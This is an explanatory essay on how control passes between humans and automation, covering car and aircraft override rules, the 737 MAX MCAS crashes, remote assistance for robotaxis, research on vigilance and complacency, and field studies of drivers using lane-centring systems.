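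Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, plan the switches together with the route. Their car can drive itself only on well-mapped roads, while a human can drive on all of them. In an ordinary route planner, the state is the car's location and the action is the next turning. Here the state also records who is driving, and the action also names who should drive next. Three rules determine what happens:

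- If the plan keeps the current driver, the car moves on as that driver would take it.
- If the plan requests a switch, the current driver continues for now, and control passes with a probability that depends on the situation.
- If the plan requests no switch, control cannot change hands.

The probability in the second rule comes from a separate, faster model of the handover. This model tracks the time remaining, the last message to the driver and an uncertain estimate of the driver's condition. It then selects between sending another message, perhaps a more insistent one, and abandoning the handover, in which case the car pulls over.

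An example with invented figures shows the advantage of combining the two plans. One route takes 30 minutes but leaves little time for the handover, which fails on one trip in ten. Each failure adds 15 minutes at the roadside, so the trip takes 31.5 minutes on average. Another route takes 31 minutes but has a long, quiet stretch for the handover, which fails on only one trip in a hundred, so the average is 31.15 minutes. The planner should pick the second route, but it would pick the first if it ignored the driver.

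Wray and colleagues call a plan "strong" if it guarantees that whoever is in control is always capable of driving on that road. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the car can always abandon a handover safely, and the paper does not test the model on drivers. The third rule also excludes cases where a driver sees danger and takes control by grabbing the wheel without any request from the planner, as real drivers do.

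### How machines settle a conflict

In cars, whose command wins usually depends on which control the driver uses. Pressing the brake generally cancels adaptive cruise control, which stays off until the driver resumes it. Pressing the accelerator overrides it only while the pedal is down, and the car then returns to its set speed. The difference is reasonable, since a driver who brakes has probably seen a problem, while a driver who accelerates may just want to pass a lorry.

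A driver's steering needs to exceed a certain force before it overrides lane centring. If a light touch were enough, a bump in the road or a hand resting on the wheel could switch the system off without the driver noticing. If the required force were too high, the driver would lose time in an emergency and might swerve when the resistance suddenly disappeared. UN Regulation No. 79, which many countries apply to steering systems, caps the force needed to override lane keeping at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.

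An airliner's computers can override the pilot. In normal operation, a modern Airbus's computers will not let the aircraft bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however hard the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777 has softer limits, which resist the pilot but give way to extra force. The Airbus limits let a frightened pilot pull back fully without overstressing the wings, while Boeing's leave room for an emergency that the designers did not imagine. When the Airbus computers detect unreliable sensor data, they drop some of the protections and give the pilot more authority.

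### Does the human always win?

A rule that the human's command always wins is attractive, partly because it makes clear who is responsible. The human's command did take priority in a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit, with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. This is a Level 2 system, so the driver was responsible throughout. At the end of the street, where traffic has to turn right, the car went straight on, crossed a driveway and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside.

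According to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had overridden the self-driving system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had given a similar account in a social media post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), adding that the pedal was still down after the crash. The driver had told police that self-driving was on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a driver can override part of a system while it is engaged.

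The cause is still under investigation, and a pedal position alone can't show whether the driver meant to press the accelerator. But the case is a fairly clear test of the rule, because the person's terrible command took priority over the automation's. In principle, a car with a map and cameras has enough information to determine that full power makes no sense 200 metres from the end of a residential street. Some cars already cut power when the driver presses the accelerator hard with an obstacle just in front, though mostly at parking speeds.

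The argument against a broader limit is that drivers occasionally need full power, for example to get off a railway crossing. A car that wrongly withheld it would be just as dangerous, and the driver could not correct it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Both had a low-level function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS took the angle from a single sensor, which gave a false reading in both accidents.

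The conflict with the pilots went in cycles:

1. MCAS tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about 9 seconds, and the nose went down.
2. A pilot pressed the trim switch on the control wheel, which interrupted MCAS and tilted the stabiliser back.
3. The pilot released the switch.
4. Five seconds later, because the false reading had not changed, MCAS started again.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped automatic nose-down trim. It did not stop MCAS.

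The pilots could override the function at any given moment. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times and mostly kept pace with it. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the nose-down trim built up. The stabiliser is another integrator, so its position depends on the sum of all the movements. If the function moves it 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot moves it back 2 degrees each time, it is 2 degrees further nose-down after four rounds.

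The pilots could also override MCAS permanently with a pair of switches that cut power to the electric trim. The Ethiopian crew used them, but then had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which air loads made extremely difficult at the aircraft's high speed. Later electric trim commands in the flight data indicate that the crew had restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

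Boeing's redesign kept MCAS but limited its authority. The system now compares readings from two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and it cannot tilt the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

That seems a better guide than ranking person and machine. The Katy crash suggests that a low layer may need the power to refuse a human command, but a single sensor is too weak a basis for refusal. If a pilot has clearly rejected what a function is doing, the function should not restart automatically five seconds later. These conditions would not resolve every case. A full press of the accelerator also looks like a clear rejection, and the pedal alone doesn't show whether the driver pressed it by mistake or in an emergency.

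### Remote driving and remote assistance

The person who helps a driverless taxi or lorry may be in another city. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes over a mobile connection. In remote assistance, staff answer questions or propose a path, while the vehicle keeps control of the fast loops that steer and brake.

Connection delay makes direct control considerably harder. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, the connection would add 0.3 seconds to a US remote driver's own delay of 0.3 seconds, doubling it to 0.6. The usable bandwidth would fall from 0.42 Hz to 0.21 Hz for a driver in the US and to 0.16 Hz for one abroad.

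In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff were allowed to do. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a maker of driverless lorries replied that its staff could only advise, and that the lorry would follow a suggestion only when it could do so safely. If nobody replied to the lorry, it would pull off the road by itself. Most of the other companies described similar arrangements. The table combines the companies' letters with further figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

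| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, redirect, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it | Not disclosed |
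| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

The senator's staff seem to overstate the danger of Waymo's slower overseas link for remote assistance. Waymo's agents take seconds to receive a request, review it and reply, so another 100 milliseconds makes little difference. The staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can be dangerous, but that research concerns remote driving. With a total delay of 5 seconds, the bandwidth would be 0.025 Hz, which is far too low for steering but adequate for deciding which way to go around a parked van.

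Advice also needs far fewer people than remote driving, which takes one driver for each car being driven. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half worked in the Philippines, and a specialist team in the US handled collisions and other complex events. The agents waited in a pool for requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and Waymo reports that its cars resolved the vast majority of requests before an agent had answered.

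Tesla permits remote operators to take direct control of a car when everything else has failed. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, the car must be stationary when the operator takes over and cannot exceed 10 mph. By July 2026, Tesla had reported three crashes under remote control, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). One operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph, and the third hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the first two cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers.

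Crash reports would rarely include remote interventions that succeeded, so Electrek's point that every intervention in these reports ended in a collision does not show how often interventions fail. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate that rate without the number of successes. The individual cases are more informative. At 2 mph, a car moves about half a metre in 0.6 seconds, so delay is unlikely to explain the collision with the tree stump. The operator probably couldn't see the stump.

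Waymo has a comparable tool for a car stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, the company had used the tool only in training.

A remote person's input can be dangerous even when the fast loops stay in the car. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the incident is under investigation, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

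All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would disregard unsafe advice. A car can do that when its sensors contradict the advice, for example when they detect a cyclist about to enter the path an agent has proposed. It is much less able to do so when it has sent the agent a question because its own information was inconclusive. In Austin, the agent could not steer or brake the car, but the agent's one-word answer set it moving.

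Remote staff can also be useful at this level. The NTSB reports that after another Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car could brake by itself but needed a person for these later steps.

Phil Koopman, an engineer and longtime critic of the industry's safety claims, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers. He thinks the distinction between advising and driving obscures the real issue, which is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. Measuring that would require knowing how often the staff intervene, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo's figures do give an upper limit on the time agents spend per ride. With 70 agents on duty around the clock and 400,000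 rides a week, the average could be no more than 106 seconds, even if every agent were always busy.

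## Why do people stop watching automation that works?

Waymo's remote agents can wait until a car requests help, but drivers using partial automation get no prompt before many failures, so they have to keep watching a system that nearly always works.

People can stop watching reliable automation for at least three reasons. Their attention may fade with time, as a sentry's does late in a shift. They may turn to another task. Or they may have learned from the automation's long good record that it needs little watching. A driver might miss a stationary lorry for any of these reasons, but the remedies differ. Rest might restore fading attention, but it would not help an alert driver who has decided that the car can cope.

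### Attention that fades

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the decline of vigilance because radar operators were missing submarines towards the end of their watches. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small regular steps, and they had to respond whenever it made a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from this line of research.

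Psychologists still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the effort of watching drains a limited mental resource. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose almost the opposite, that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do. The person watching would need rest under the first explanation and more work under the second.

*The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone. That is hard to dispute, but how much a lapse matters depends on the system. A two-second lapse makes no difference when monitoring a tank that takes an hour to fill, but a car at 70 mph travels more than 60 metres in those two seconds.

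Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested whether attention also declines in people supervising automation. In their 1996 experiment, the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session on a flight simulator. One group ran three tasks at the same time, a second only monitored, and a third did a simple visual watching task. In both the simple task and the three-task version, more people caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, so attention can fade within half an hour. Only about half of the people running all three tasks caught the failure, which suggests that the other tasks also made it harder to catch.

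### Attention that goes to other tasks

Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America had already tested this directly. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks to do at once on a single screen:

- **Tracking:** use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window.
- **Fuel management:** keep two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off.
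- **Monitoring:** watch four gauges for a pointer that has moved away from its normal position.

The participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while automation monitored the gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred at unpredictable times. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the pointer went back to normal within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared itself.

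The automation caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5% reliability) or nine (56.25%), and the participant had to catch the rest. In one group, reliability stayed the same throughout, high for half of the participants and low for the other half. In the other group, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The researchers had told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, but had also told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

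According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, participants with variable automation detected 82% of the failures, and those with constant automation detected 33%. The two groups started at a similar level but differed clearly from the second ten-minute block onwards. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the automation off, leaving participants to handle all 16 malfunctions in each block. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

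Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran a second experiment, bringing the total to 40 people, in which monitoring the gauges was the only task. Participants caught nearly every failure, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. People missed failures when they also had two other tasks, but this result shows that the pointers were easy enough to see and that half an hour was not too long to watch them.

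This result also counts against Young and Stanton's theory, at least in this setting, because the people with the least to do performed best. But the gauges showed a malfunction about every 40 seconds, which kept the display fairly busy. Driving on an empty motorway at night may be a better test of what happens when people have too little to do.

A separate study in the 1992 report shows that looking away from an automated task can help people do their other tasks better. Another 24 young adults did the same three tasks, and the software took over one task at a time for ten minutes. Tracking improved when the software handled the gauges or the fuel, and gauge monitoring improved when it handled the tracking or the fuel. The researchers also planted small oddities in the automated task, such as a target that drifted slowly off centre. Participants later reported 50% of them in tracking, 40%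 in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They had to remember the oddities until the end of a block, so they may have noticed more than they reported.

### Trust learned from a good record

The gap between 82% and 33% depended on whether the automation's performance changed. Competing tasks alone cannot explain it, because both groups had the same tasks. Both groups also faced an average of four and a half failures per block. Within the constant group, people who faced seven failures per block did not do significantly better than those who faced two.

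Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on what she called premature cognitive commitment. Langer argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. Someone whose automation gets worse after ten minutes has a reason to reconsider, but someone whose automation performs steadily does not, even if it misses nearly half of the malfunctions.

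People also learn how much to read into an alarm's silence. Researchers distinguish between compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots steered with a joystick while watching a small display for aircraft on a collision course, with help from an alert that was right 75% of the time. The alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms in one experiment, and missed four but raised 16 false alarms in another.

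With the alert that rarely missed a conflict, the pilots were less ready to act on a warning, but they steered better and judged the conflicts more accurately, probably because they could leave the traffic display alone while the alert was silent. Relying on a good alarm in this way is sensible. A driver whose partial automation has given no warnings for an hour may relax for the same reason, but that silence is much weaker evidence that the road is safe, because the car may give no warning of a hazard it has not detected.

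A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose failures occur at random at a rate of f per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is exp(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is about 3. A driver who has seen no failure in n hours can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. After 300 hours without a serious failure, which a commuter might drive in a year, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100 hours. To establish a rate below one in 10,000 hours, the driver would need about 30,000 hours without a failure.

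People don't need a machine to be very reliable before they start depending on it. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work in which people kept using alerts that were right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would have done better to ignore them.

### How often is it worth looking?

Watching a machine that never fails would waste effort, so at some point it must be reasonable to look away. A simple model shows where that point is.

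Suppose each check causes a loss c, in time or in neglect of other work. Failures occur at rate f, and each one does L in damage per hour until somebody finds it. The person checks every T hours.

1. Checking costs c/T per hour.
2. A failure starts, on average, halfway between two checks, so it lasts T/2 before the person finds it. Undetected failures therefore cost fLT/2 per hour.
3. The total is c/T + fLT/2. Setting its derivative to zero gives −c/T² + fL/2 = 0.
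4. The best interval is T = √(2c/(fL)).

Say a plant operator has to walk to a pump to look for leaks. Each check costs £5 of the operator's time, and a leak wastes £100 an hour.

| Leaks occur once in | Best time between checks | Average time to find a leak | Cost of each leak | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | £500 | £1.00 |
| 100,000 hours | 100 hours | 50 hours | £5,000 | £0.10 |

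When leaks become a hundred times rarer, the operator should check a tenth as often and will take ten times as long to find one. The plant's total cost still falls by 90%. But anyone who investigates a single leak will find that it ran for two days and that nobody had looked at the pump.

In the model, a failure does its damage gradually and late detection still helps. This doesn't hold for a car approaching a stationary lorry, where it doesn't help if the driver notices too late to avoid a crash.

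Let W be the time budget for catching a failure, and D the cost of missing it. If the driver looks every T seconds and T is longer than W, the share of failures caught is W/T. The total cost is then:

c/T + fD(1 − W/T) = fD − (fDW − c)/T

The driver's best policy is to look every W seconds if fDW is greater than c, and never to look if fDW is less than c. Looking up only now and then is never best. In the first case, the cost keeps falling as T gets shorter, until T equals W, because looking more often than that catches nothing extra. In the second case, the cost keeps falling as T gets longer.

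The example in the first section allowed about 2.5 seconds. Suppose the car fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the driver values the trouble of each look at a penny. Looking every 2.5 seconds is worthwhile if a missed failure costs more than £14,400, which a motorway crash easily could. If failures become a hundred times rarer, the threshold rises to £1.44 million, and a fatal crash would probably still justify the effort. It clearly makes sense to stop looking only when failures are ten thousand times rarer than the original rate, which raises the threshold to £144 million, and at that point there is little reason to require a supervisor.

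So as automation improves, the plant operator should check less often, but the driver should look just as often until the car is good enough to drive unwatched. A driver who has learned the plant operator's habit from years of using other reliable machines will look too rarely.

### Is rare checking a mistake?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticised the concept of complacency on the basis of sampling. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even an ideal monitor will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't show that the person was complacent. To show that, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and then find that they looked less often.

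The Parasuraman experiments do not establish exactly how often a participant should have looked at the gauges, because the 1992 report does not specify how serious a missed malfunction was compared with a poorly tracked target. The researchers had also told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies a standard of this kind and applies it to published data from such an experiment. In its model, the best way to sample the gauges does not depend on how reliable the automation is. The same is true in the deadline model above, where the best interval between looks is ten seconds, the duration of a fault, whether a block has two failures or seven, as long as looking is worthwhile. If people looked at regular intervals and caught every fault visible when they looked, the 82% group looked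 about every 12 seconds and the 33% group about every 30.

By the published model's standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. The paper argues that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, presumably because complacent people should get worse at monitoring the longer the automation works well.

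That is a fair objection to one account of how trust develops, but it does not make the constant group's behaviour rational. Both groups faced the same average number of failures, so an ideal monitor would have behaved much the same in either group. The constant group also seems to have gained nothing by checking the gauges less. If people had been trading one task off against another, that group should have done better at tracking or fuel management, but the 1992 report found no significant difference between the groups in either.

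A driver who reads a message instead of watching the road gets all the benefit, while other road users suffer part of the harm if there is a crash. The amount of watching that is rational for the driver may therefore be too little for everyone else.

### Is "complacency" only a label?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, objects instead that the word "complacency" explains nothing. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) uses complacency as its main example of a "folk model", a piece of everyday psychology that passes for science. Dekker and Hollnagel object that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things that researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

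*The danger of losing situation awareness*, a later article by Dekker, repeats a joke by the psychologist John Flach about how circular this reasoning can become. In the joke, investigators conclude that a crew lost track of the situation because they were complacent, and they know the crew were complacent because they lost track of the situation.

The complaint is justified for many accident investigations. The coding manual for NASA's collection of aviation incident reports defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lapse in vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An investigator reading a pilot's account weeks later cannot measure the pilot's self-satisfaction. It is also much easier to judge whether the assumption was unjustified once something has gone wrong.

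Dekker's criticism is less convincing against the experiments. Parasuraman and his colleagues predicted that the constant-reliability group would miss more failures, and the results could have proved them wrong. However, they did not record where people looked, so they had to infer poor monitoring from missed failures, an inference Dekker distrusts.

Eye tracking can close that gap by letting a researcher count a driver's glances at the road before anything has failed and compare the count with the number needed to meet the deadline. A claim of complacency can then be proved false, and it implies nothing about the driver's character. Dekker and Hollnagel themselves recommend studying the characteristics of people's performance rather than inferring states of mind. Counting glances does this, so the disagreement may be more about the word "complacency" than about what to measure.

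Dekker also overstates the sampling argument when he writes that Moray and Inagaki showed complacency to be "nonsense". They argued that a missed failure is not enough to prove complacency, so other evidence might still prove it.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

If people watch less when automation does more, a more capable system should leave them worse prepared for its failures. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

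In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of a given stage of the work or covered later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then correlated this ranking with people's results on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result.

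The average correlation was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked and −0.34 for performance after it failed. It was −0.24 for workload, so people had somewhat less to do, and −0.29 for situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). The effect was strongest when the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. The correlation for performance after a failure was then −0.90, but that figure comes from only two experiments.

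Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that any of this applies to skilled people doing real work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Among those four, routine performance improved with more automation in the experiment with airline pilots and worsened in the one with military personnel directing drones, while the other two found no difference.

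This is a good reason for caution, but it is mostly an absence of evidence. Only one of the four studies, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank real systems this way. They cite a US aviation working group that found several airlines had written policies around a simple scale of automation levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations, which don't form a single order from less to more automation.

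*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full nuclear control-room simulator, with different amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a fall. The expected effects on workload and on the handling of failures did not appear.

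Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied with five objections. The most important is that the crews had to deal with a valve that did not close, while the procedure system helping them kept working. People would be expected to cope with a broken valve at least as well when they have more help. A proper test would have made the procedure system stop or give wrong advice.

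The study also measured situation awareness in an odd way. Operators rated how important various plant readings were, but somebody can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues add that there were only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare this with performance when something went wrong. Operators also reported feeling more out of touch as the automation increased, but the study gave this little weight.

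Given these objections, the control-room study does not refute the lumberjack effect. But the objections don't establish the effect among professionals either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Johnson (2025), in a paper on human-centred industry, still cites the 2014 result as showing "clear trade-offs" and does not limit the claim to students or simple tasks.

Skraaning and Jamieson responded in 2024 that experimenters define failure too narrowly. In most experiments, the automation simply stops or makes an unexplained mistake. In real accidents, it has often worked as designed but on bad information, as MCAS did when a single sensor gave a false reading. By that standard, a trial in which only the procedure system breaks down would also miss much of what goes wrong in practice.

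Driving has many failures of this kind. When a car using BlueCruise at 70 mph does not slow for a stationary vehicle, no component has broken and no fault light comes on, so the dashboard looks normal to a driver who glances at it.

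## What do drivers do when the car steers itself?

A driver who has stopped supervising a car may be looking at a phone, sitting with both hands in their lap, or looking at the road while thinking about something else. Cabin cameras can record the first two. Thoughts are harder to measure, so researchers ask drivers about them afterwards or time their responses to a small extra signal.

Taking hands off the wheel, looking away from the road and letting the mind wander don't always occur together. A driver using BlueCruise's hands-free mode may be watching the road closely. A driver whose mind is wandering may be slow to notice a hazard even when looking straight at it.

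### A month with lane centring

The best-known road trials come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car offered adaptive cruise control alone or Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring. Instruments recorded every trip. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they handled a phone or other electronics, or took both hands off the wheel.

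Drivers using Pilot Assist handled their phones and took their hands off the wheel more often as the weeks went by. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures IIHS issued after finding errors in the video coding.

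The paper's multiples are easy to misread because it compares odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The 17 is probably a ratio of odds. If drivers had both hands off in 1% of observations at the start, 17 times the odds would mean about 15% at the end. If they started at 10%, it would mean 65%, only six and a half times as often.

With adaptive cruise control alone, the Volvo drivers were no more disengaged than when driving by hand, and sometimes less. The most likely reason is that without lane centring they still had to steer, so they could not look down at a phone for long.

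But only four of the ten used adaptive cruise control alone once they knew the car, and they used it rarely. Another ten volunteers drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control. They looked at or picked up a phone more often with the system on than off, and the difference grew over the month, but they did not text or let go of the wheel more often. IIHS later left these drivers out of the corrected analysis because their data had not gone through the same checks. On this evidence, drivers seem to let go of the wheel more only with lane centring, but they may reach for a phone more even with adaptive cruise control alone.

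*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to groups of ten, ten and nine drivers, comparing the first two weeks with the last two. In two groups, distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist increased in the second half, as in the first trial. In the group of nine, both were high from the beginning.

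The researchers had not expected that. They suggest that these drivers spent a lot of time on roads where the system performs well, and so relaxed sooner. If so, drivers may stop watching closely after much less than a month of good performance. But in a group of nine, two or three people with strong phone habits could also account for much of the difference.

### Higher workload or less attention?

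*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023) summarises a University of Utah study that seems at first to contradict the IIHS trials. Thirty drivers aged 18 to 55, all new to vehicle automation, each trained on one of five cars with Level 2 systems. They drove two stretches of highway, one more demanding than the other, both by hand and with the automation on. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

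During the tests, the drivers also did a detection response task, in which a light or vibration came on every few seconds and they pressed a button as quickly as possible. People whose attention is occupied respond late, so researchers treat a slow response as a sign of high workload.

The drivers responded more slowly with the automation on than when driving by hand. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) take this to mean that they were paying more attention to the road, presumably because supervising an unfamiliar system is hard work. A drowsy driver would respond slowly too, but recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed no drop in attention or workload. The recordings offer only modest support for the researchers' interpretation, because they were less sensitive to differences between driving conditions.

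On the easier road, workload under automation fell after the weeks at home, which the researchers describe as a drop in attention to driving. The button task alone cannot establish this, because it measures how much attention a driver has to spare, not where the rest is going. A driver used to the automation might respond faster because monitoring has become easier or because they are monitoring less.

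Video from the commutes shows that drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, and less when conditions were demanding. System warnings became more frequent over the weeks, which suggests that drivers were monitoring less closely. Drivers also did more things unrelated to driving, but the study found no sign that this increase depended on whether the automation was on. Strayer and colleagues doubt that over-reliance was the direct cause, and suggest instead that people were getting comfortable in the car.

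Habits might also carry over from automated to manual driving. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle in which drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they went back to steering by hand. If that happened in Utah, manual driving in the same weeks would be a poor baseline, because the automation would already have changed how people drove manually.

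The Utah and IIHS findings can both be true. Drivers in the Utah tests had a researcher in the car and a button to press, so they were unlikely to start texting. The volunteers in the IIHS trials had weeks of ordinary driving to form habits.

The studies also measure different parts of a trip. Suppose a driver watches the road harder than usual for 95% of an hour's drive and reads messages for the other 5%. The average workload could be higher than in manual driving, even though the driver did not watch the road for three minutes. Camera footage would show those three minutes, but it would not show whether a driver looking straight ahead was thinking about something else.

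Road choice also complicates the comparison, because drivers tend to switch automation on where driving is easy, and they might pick up a phone there anyway. The Utah team used several comparison conditions to account for differences in road, weather and traffic, which may be another reason it found less evidence against the automation.

### Feeling aware and being aware

Phone use and workload matter mainly because they may cause a driver to miss a hazard. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia that tested hazard recognition directly. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with automation or by hand, and rated their own awareness of the situation.

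Drivers with automation rated themselves higher but recognised hazards later, travelling further before they responded to both predictable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Downes does not report the number of participants or the size of the delay, so the account supports the direction of the effect but not an estimate of how much it matters.

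A driver who responds late may still have been watching the road. Someone driving by hand has to act on seeing a pedestrian, but someone in an automated car may see the pedestrian just as early and wait to find out whether the car will brake. George Nasser, the study's lead author, thinks drivers monitor less as their trust grows, but the distance travelled before a response would reflect both reduced monitoring and this kind of waiting.

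The self-ratings are a reason to be cautious about surveys. A driver who doesn't have to steer has more time to look around and may sincerely feel more aware. In Utah, too, drivers said that they became more comfortable letting their minds wander but that they kept monitoring in case they had to take over.

A 2026 simulator experiment in Japan examined how trust develops. Fifty-five drivers who had never used Level 2 automation supervised it for 15 minutes on an expressway, at about 80 km/h. Before the drive, each heard a five-minute briefing that was either basic, about how the system works, or about its limits. They rated their trust in the system four times, on a scale from 0 to 100.

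| When drivers gave the rating | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 54 |
| After the briefing | 58 |
| After a short practice drive | 69 |
| After the 15-minute drive | 68 |

Which briefing drivers received made no significant difference to their trust. Most of the increase in trust came with the short practice drive, so a few minutes of smooth performance raised it more than any briefing did. The main drive did not raise trust further, perhaps because it ended with the car ahead braking harder than the automation could match.

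The experiment is weaker evidence that attention declines. Drivers reported only once, at the end, how much of the time their minds had wandered, and the average answer was about a third. Drivers whose trust had grown more tended to report more mind-wandering, but the correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between people and doesn't show whether the trust or the mind-wandering came first.

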